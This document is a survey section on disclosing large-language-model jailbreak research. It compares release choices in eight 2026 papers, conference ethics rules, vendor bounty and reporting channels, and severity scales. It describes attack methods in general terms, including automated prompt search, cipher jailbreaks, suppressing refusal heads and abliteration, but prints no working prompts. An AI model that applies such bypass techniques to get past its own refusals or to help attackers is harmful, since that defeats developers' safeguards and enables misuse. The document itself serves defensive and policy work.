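### Eight decisions about what to release

A survey's yes-or-no codes cannot capture some of the choices researchers make in individual papers. Among the eight compared here, only Yin and colleagues explain refusal from a model's internals. Three others build software that writes jailbreak prompts. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, fine-tuned a model to argue with its target over several turns. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, generated prompts with an evolutionary search that needs only the target's replies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense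 strategies*, combined elements of known attacks into single prompts. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports using ciphers to jailbreak commercial models.

The remaining three papers concern AI agents or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) studies how the instructions given to attackers influence what they find. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes an automated method for attacking agents, and *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes a way to control agents through safety warnings. A dash in the table means the paper's statement does not address the point.

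| Paper | Code | Attack data | Vendors told | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Public | Drawn from public benchmarks and known attacks | — | Attacks already known, editing needs white-box access, defenders lack understanding |
| Wang and colleagues | Public | Attack features and templates public, results encrypted | — | A conference's open-science policy |
| *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic* | Supplied with the paper | Aggregate results | — | Helps defenders test and repair systems |
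| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Public, with starting prompts | Discovered attacks withheld | Not before submission, attacks available to them on request | Similar methods already widely available |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Public | Successful prompts withheld, available on request | No | Framings already known, exact wording could help attackers |
| *On the Framing Effect* | — | Withheld, available on request to researchers and affected developers | Promised before any release | Replies contain usable harmful content |
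| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* | — | — | Yes: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Reduce harm from the research |
| *Voluntary Servitude* | Test software on request | One example per type, the rest on request after an embargo | Yes, all of them, before any release | Treats the attack as a vulnerability |

These papers illustrate the range of choices, so the counts do not estimate how common each one is. The papers also show that "releasing the code" and "withholding the attack" can mean very different things.

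Owiredu-Ashley tested three commercial models in March 2026 or shortly before, and four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. He withheld the prompts that worked, but he lists the release of his attacker model among his contributions. He fine-tuned this 70-billion-parameter model because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Anyone with the model and enough computing power can generate new prompts. The withheld prompts will stop working as developers retrain their models, but the attacker model may stay useful for longer.

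Alotaibi and Ahmed's choice has the same weakness. They withheld the attacks they discovered but published the search that finds them, which by their measurements needs a median of 24 queries to the target and one consumer graphics card. Wang and colleagues instead encrypted the harmful replies, which an attacker could obtain by running the attack, and published the attack's templates.

One argument for publishing such software is that a developer can rerun it against every new version of a model, which a fixed list of prompts does not allow, but the software doesn't have to be public for that. *Voluntary Servitude* had the most restrictive release of the eight. Its researchers notified the provider of every model they tested, the makers of four browser agents and two sellers of attack detectors. Each notice included a defence and began a ninety-day embargo, with extensions where a fix was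 under way. The paper prints the defence in full, so defenders don't have to wait for the embargo to end.

### "The attack is already public"

Yin and colleagues, Owiredu-Ashley, and Alotaibi and Ahmed all rely on some version of this reason. It fits Yin and colleagues' paper best, because they analysed published attacks such as GCG and PAIR and so released no new jailbreak prompts. They did show that suppressing as few as eight attention heads can stop Llama 3 from refusing, but an attacker with the weights could already get roughly the same effect by erasing the refusal direction.

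Owiredu-Ashley told no vendor about his successful prompts because they used general framings, such as an academic or a simulated setting, that earlier papers had described. Yet he withheld the exact wording because it "could provide operational uplift to adversarial users". Both statements can be true, since a known idea can be worded in new and more effective ways. But if the wording would help attackers, it would also help the company whose model it defeated, so his reason for keeping the prompts from the public is also a reason to send them to the vendors.

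An attack can also keep working after it becomes known. Lent and colleagues point out that a weakness in a language model may be inherent, or may take prohibitively expensive retraining to remove. Three of Owiredu-Ashley's four jailbreaks worked on the first turn, against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, long after the framings became known. He tried each combination of request and model only once, so the success rate is uncertain, but the successes show that the models had no reliable defence.

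When a known attack still works, a paper can add risk by making it cheaper or easier to run. For example, the number of abliterated open-weight models grew after Heretic appeared. That an attack is already known is a sound reason to publish when the paper reproduces or explains it in the form in which it already circulates. The reason is weaker when the paper automates or improves the attack, and Shevlane and Dafoe object that every researcher in a field could give this reason.

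### "The attack needs white-box access"

Yin and colleagues note that suppressing attention heads requires access to a model's internals, which limits misuse in practice. This is correct for hosted models, whose customers can only send text. The requirement doesn't protect open-weight models, where the added risk depends on whether suppressing heads is easier or more effective than the methods attackers already have.

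It also fails when the white-box method produces text that transfers, as GCG suffixes can. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe AmpleGCG, a model trained on successful GCG suffixes to write new ones, which transferred at high rates to closed models including GPT-3.5. Someone using these suffixes needs no access to any model's internals, and neither does someone using the strings that Huang and colleagues built with Llama 3's refusal direction and used on closed GPT models.

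How much the need for white-box access limits attackers therefore depends on what a finding lets them produce. If it yields only an edit to weights or activations, the need for access is a real limit for hosted models. If it can guide a search over prompts, only the person running the search needs access, and others can use the resulting prompts without it. Yin and colleagues' finding falls between these cases because a search could target the heads they identified. Winninger and colleagues' search targeting such heads had only modest success on the Llama and Gemma models, which supports Yin and colleagues' judgement for now, though a better search might change that.

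### "Defenders need to know"

Lent and colleagues give the best argument for this reason. They argue that defenders are short of time, while criminals have a strong incentive to rebuild an attack from a paper's description. They cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers were using more than half of the most widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. If a paper describes an attack well enough for criminals to reproduce it but omits the code, the omission may mainly slow defenders. By this standard, the 36% of papers without usable code fall short, especially those justified as raising awareness.

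This reason for publishing holds when a paper gives defenders something they can apply, such as the detector code that Yin and colleagues published. It is weaker when a paper offers only an attack. Four of the 54 papers on hacking agents included advice for defending specifically against AI attackers.

Defenders who need the attack itself may not need it to be public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes publishing aggregate results and scoring methods, but giving the exact prompts only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Part of its argument is that developers may train on public prompts, deliberately or not, and a higher score would then no longer show that a model resists unfamiliar jailbreaks. Public release can therefore harm defenders even if no attacker uses the prompts.

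Controlled access requires someone to decide who qualifies, and an unknown researcher may wait longer than one at a large laboratory. Happe and Cito raise the same question of fairness about model providers that restrict access to cybersecurity capabilities. Results that few people can reproduce are also harder to correct, which matters in a field where reported success depends so much on judges and baselines. Publishing the explanation, the defence and the scoring method while restricting the working prompts preserves most of the scientific value, but reviewers still need access to the prompts to check the success rates.

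### "A search engine gives the same information"

This reason is common in arguments about jailbreaks, but none of the eight papers relies on it. It concerns the harmful replies, not the method used to obtain them, so at most it can show that a successful jailbreak does little damage.

That argument is plausible for requests that ask for a well-documented fact, but it fails for requests that ask the model to make something. Owiredu-Ashley's test requests included a phishing email in a bank's name, a fake academic abstract and a script for flooding a server with traffic. A search engine may find examples of all three, but it will not write a new email for a particular bank or change a script when it fails. The researchers who studied red-teaming instructions evidently did not consider the replies in their study harmless. They cut off a narrative about making ricin, a poison, before the steps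 someone could follow, and kept the full set of replies private.

To test the claim that a jailbroken model's replies are no more harmful than a web search, researchers would have to give comparable groups of people the same task, with a jailbroken model for one group and only a search engine for the other. An attack success rate cannot settle the question, because judges rate each reply on its own and not what it adds to freely available sources. Researchers who accept the claim should also be modest about their results, since a high success rate would then show that the model broke its developer's rules but not that anyone is in more danger.

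### What security conferences required in 2026

Conferences can reject papers that handle these questions badly. Their rules became stricter partly because of a study in which researchers tried to introduce flaws into the Linux kernel without its developers' consent. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, which was later withdrawn. The university's institutional review board had ruled that the study did not involve human subjects.

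Such boards rarely review jailbreak research. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, states that he needed no review because his subjects were commercial models. Conferences are therefore one of the few outside checks before publication. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference encourages an item or requires it only in some circumstances.

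| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | — | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | — | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
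| IEEE EuroS&P | — | Required | — | — | — |
| ACM AsiaCCS | — | — | — | — | — |

All six reserve the right to reject a paper that does not deal adequately with ethics, although EuroS&P and AsiaCCS explain what they want in only a sentence or two. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Applied to a paper on refusal, they would ask its authors to:

1. Identify who has a stake in the work, such as the model's developer, its users and the possible victims of misuse.
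2. Weigh the harms of doing and publishing the research against the benefits, and explain the decision to go ahead.
3. Describe how they reduced the harms, or list the ones they left unmitigated.
4. Disclose any vulnerability to the vendor, where this applies.

The impact statement that Yin and colleagues wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML would probably need more work to pass. It names the risk of misuse and gives three reasons why the risk is low, but it does not identify who might be harmed or describe any remaining harm. Few papers on hacking agents would have passed either. Of 54 such papers, 37% had a separate ethics section, and four weighed harms against benefits and explained the decision to proceed. Most were written before the rules took effect, so Happe and Cito treat these figures as a baseline rather than as evidence of violations.

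For jailbreak papers, the rules don't make clear whether getting past a model's refusal counts as a vulnerability that researchers must disclose. Happe and Cito think it should, and recommend giving providers time to respond before the method becomes widely known. The rules also don't make clear what to do when a rule on ethics conflicts with one on openness. Wang and colleagues cite ACM CCS's open-science policy to explain why they released their code and templates, and the conference also asks authors to describe mitigations where applicable.

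Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap they found, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about stakeholders and possible harms. They recommend that conferences ask directly about the conditions of release and about help for defenders. Another weakness is that four of the six conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, which the US government has archived without naming a replacement, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues. Lent and colleagues give more specific advice, telling researchers to contact vendors 60 to 90 days before publication, to make a reasonable effort to alert the providers of open models, and to ask whether a paper should appear at all if its code is too dangerous to release.

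## Channels for reporting a jailbreak or a weakness in refusal

Lent and colleagues advise contacting vendors before publishing, which assumes that vendors have someone to contact. Software companies have had reporting channels for decades. AI companies have adopted them for flaws in their websites and code, but much less for jailbreaks.

### How software companies handle a reported flaw

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor, who has a limited time to fix it before the finder publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave put this period, called an embargo, at a few months. During the embargo, the finder may warn others affected by the flaw. The vendor has a reason to act because the flaw will become public anyway. The delay also keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before a fix exists.

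When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can manage the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It coordinates fixes among the vendors, arranges the embargo and then publishes an advisory, so no single vendor can suppress the finding permanently.

Anthropic follows a similar pattern for its own software. In its May 2026 security bounty policy, it promises to acknowledge reports within three working days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Researchers may publish once Anthropic has agreed to the timing, and may report similar flaws to other companies. The policy excludes jailbreaks and gives only an email address for reporting them.

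### Why jailbreaks fit this process badly

A vendor can usually confirm a software flaw by following the finder's steps, but a jailbreak may work on only one attempt in ten. A developer who tries such a prompt ten times has a 35% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and may then close the report as impossible to reproduce.

Checking a fix is harder still. If a prompt worked 10% of the time before a change, there is a 12% chance that 20 attempts afterward will all fail even if the change did nothing. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 failures in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

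Jailbreak fixes are also less final than software patches. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. A software patch provides a clear date for publishing the flaw, whereas someone has to judge when a jailbreak's success rate has fallen far enough to publish it.

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and one company may fix it before another has read the report. A flaw in one model can also recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that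 filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Waiting for a fix before publishing a weakness in an open-weight model may not help, because the fix can't reach copies people have already downloaded. Waiting can protect only later versions and hosted models.

### Proposals for flaw reports, legal protection and a coordination centre

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* names three obstacles to fixing flaws in AI systems: researchers have no culture of reporting flaws, there are few places to report them, and outside testers have no legal protection. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper's remedies in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

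They propose a standard report that covers the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's replies, the finder should add how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. This would help developers reproduce the flaw, because a developer who knows that a prompt works one time in ten will try it more than ten times.

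Researchers need legal protection because a company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and trying to obtain harmful replies usually violates its usage policy. The paper recommends that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's rules for testing. It also recommends bounties that cover safety flaws as well as security flaws, and a reporting system that lets people track their report anonymously, which a plain email address does not allow.

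A Disclosure Coordination Center would do for AI what CERT/CC does for software. It would pass each report to the affected developers, data providers, app makers, model hubs and government agencies, and later to the public. It would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. Myers, in an article for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the team was in talks with partners about a pilot. Including model hubs helps with open-weight models, because a hub can reach people who download a model after its developer has stopped updating it.

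### Missing channels, broad secrecy and self-graded severity

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote their critique in August 2026, drawing partly on their own experience of reporting jailbreaks. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for such reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme.

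Google's stated reason for turning these reports away is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if a lasting fix does take as long as Google says, that doesn't justify turning reports away, since its researchers would still need to know what to work on. The buttons are a poor substitute because a user can label one reply as unsafe but has nowhere to describe the method behind it, and gets no acknowledgement.

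A reporting address does not guarantee a reply either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak with evidence of very dangerous replies, and received only an automated response. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* describes one finding that its author reported to three companies in April and May 2026. OpenAI engaged within days, Google did not reply, and the author received no meaningful feedback from Anthropic's user-safety address. Anthropic's security policy of 7 May listed an apparently different address for jailbreaks, so part of the problem may have been that the report went to the wrong one.

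Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence, because a record of known risks could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular case.

Their second complaint concerns non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers can earn up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that yields detailed harmful answers to a set of biology questions. They must apply and sign an NDA, and in return they get the test questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers.

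Anthropic says the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality, and there are good reasons to keep the test questions private. But participants also need consent to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme, even resolved ones, while Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's bounty terms also cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether someone bound by either agreement may warn a rival company whose model has the same weakness.

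Companies also grade the reports they receive. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale from an internal rubric and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" what qualifies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because a successful universal jailbreak is bad publicity. They want companies to publish their rubrics, allow appeals to an independent expert, and disclose how often they overrule that expert. They would also limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful replies, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow reports to governments and other affected companies.

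In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them, tell every affected company and relevant government body at once, and pay bounties from a fund the companies contribute to. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak, which no outsider can currently measure.

### What a finder can use now

Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5, which opened after the government lifted its controls on the model, already meets several of these demands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than severity, because biological jailbreaks are at least as serious. The table compares the main channels, and its entries for OpenAI and CERT/CC come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

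| Channel | What it covers | Conditions for the finder | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure, no jailbreaks | Follow the research rules | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cyber jailbreaks of that model | No NDA, no payment | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Application and NDA | Only with consent, even after a fix |
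| OpenAI's bounty | Jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Application and NDA | Only with consent |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities from any vendor | Embargo | After the embargo |

Anthropic has also said it is setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock and will notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

Companies can share what they learn through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members, and ask it to disclose how much they use the agreement. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with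 competitors.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to set an initial level:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.
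2. Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Reviewers may raise the initial level, for example when a jailbreak has no fix in the near term, but they may not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have scored high if no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

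A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on the discoverability axis, while a public one gets the maximum score. Since Anthropic plans to base its response on the severity level, a researcher who reports privately could get a slower response than one who posts the jailbreak online. The scoring reflects a real difference in immediate danger, but it weakens the incentive to report privately.

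*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government grade jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, assess the severity and authorise publication. This would address the problem of developers grading themselves, but it would also let officials decide when researchers may publish.

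The proposed criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also include depth, which is whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, over a conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. Depth matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps.

According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its own framework in November 2026 to give developers a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The framework grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would make it harder for one company to dismiss a jailbreak that another treats as serious, if both publish their scores.

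### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026, builds on the 2025 proposals for standard reports and coordination. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. Only two forms asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

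The survey counted nine systems as allowing public disclosure, including one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies' forms are for security vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks, so the count only seems to contradict Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

A person filing a report with FLARE-AI is first asked whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the tool directs those reporters to the appropriate authorities. Other reports have six required fields, and a longer path has up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the models named. The reporter chooses who gets it, or downloads the file and sends it privately. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

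Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the tool as routing reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but at launch Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

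Sharing a working jailbreak more widely also makes it more likely to leak before it is fixed. If each company told has an independent 2% chance of leaking the prompt before the fix, telling twelve companies raises the risk of a leak to 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. A reporter could reduce this risk by sending the full prompt only to those who can fix the flaw and a summary to everyone else.

### Reporting a prompt that breaks a hosted model

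Suppose a researcher finds a prompt template that gets a hosted model to help with several kinds of cyberattack on three attempts out of ten. The template also works, less often, on another company's model.

The researcher should tell both developers. If one of the models is Fable 5, the researcher can report to its programme without signing an NDA and remain free to tell the other company. A company without a jailbreak channel may be reachable only through a general safety address or a personal contact, and CERT/CC or CAISI might help get its attention. A researcher with a biological jailbreak should secure the right to warn other companies before signing a bounty's NDA.

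Each developer could generate variations of the template and train its classifiers on them. It could also search stored conversations for earlier uses and suspend the accounts responsible. CAISI could not repair either model, but it could check the fixes and test the template on other companies' models. If the researcher found the template by searching against a refusal direction or a probe on an open model, they should explain this in the report. Otherwise a developer might block the wording and miss other prompts that the same search would find.

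The researcher could withhold the template and the harmful replies and still publish the main result, which is that the safeguards of particular models on particular dates failed at a measured rate against a certain kind of prompt. The paper would need to describe the technique in general terms and give the model versions, the types of request, the number of attempts, the judge, and the success rates before and after the fix. A reviewer or a clearinghouse should get the template and rerun the test. The researcher could reasonably publish the template once both companies have measured a low success rate on their current models, including against simple variations of it.

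### Reporting a finding about refusal in many open models

Suppose instead that a researcher finds a small set of attention heads that carry most of the refusal signal in a dozen open-weight models from five developers. Switching them off makes the models comply with harmful requests.

The obvious people to tell are the five developers, hubs such as Hugging Face, and companies whose hosted models may work in a similar way. Thousands of modified copies have no vendor who could respond. One FLARE-AI report could cover the dozen models, but Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning.

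The developers could train their next models to refuse without those heads and test them before release. Companies with hosted models could look for the same weakness privately, and either retrain their models or monitor the heads for signs of harm. A hub could add a warning to the affected models or stop hosting them, but people would keep the copies they already have.

An embargo is therefore useful mainly to companies that run hosted models or are about to release new weights. Its length should depend on how long they need to test for the weakness. If erasing a refusal direction already works as well as the reported attack on the same models, with as little effort, a long delay would protect almost nobody and would hold up research on defences.

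Anthropic's severity scale handles this finding poorly. It covers only cyberattacks, and if the models can't help an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, the finding stays at level 0, even though the lack of a near-term fix would normally be grounds for raising the level. The same finding could score much higher on a later open-weight model with stronger hacking abilities, so developers should not treat a low score as permanent.

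The researcher could publish how to locate the heads, the comparison with randomly chosen heads, the size of the effect, and any defence, but withhold the edited weights, a program that automates the edit, and the list of heads for the newest and most capable models. Demonstrating the method on older models whose refusals others have already removed would let readers reproduce it while giving attackers little new. A skilled reader could still apply it to newer models, but Heretic's popularity suggests that withholding the program would matter more than withholding the list.

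If a search aimed at those heads also produces text prompts that work on hosted models, the researcher should send the prompts to the affected companies and wait for fixes before publishing the prompts. The researcher can publish the explanation of the heads sooner, unless it would let readers easily recreate the prompts.
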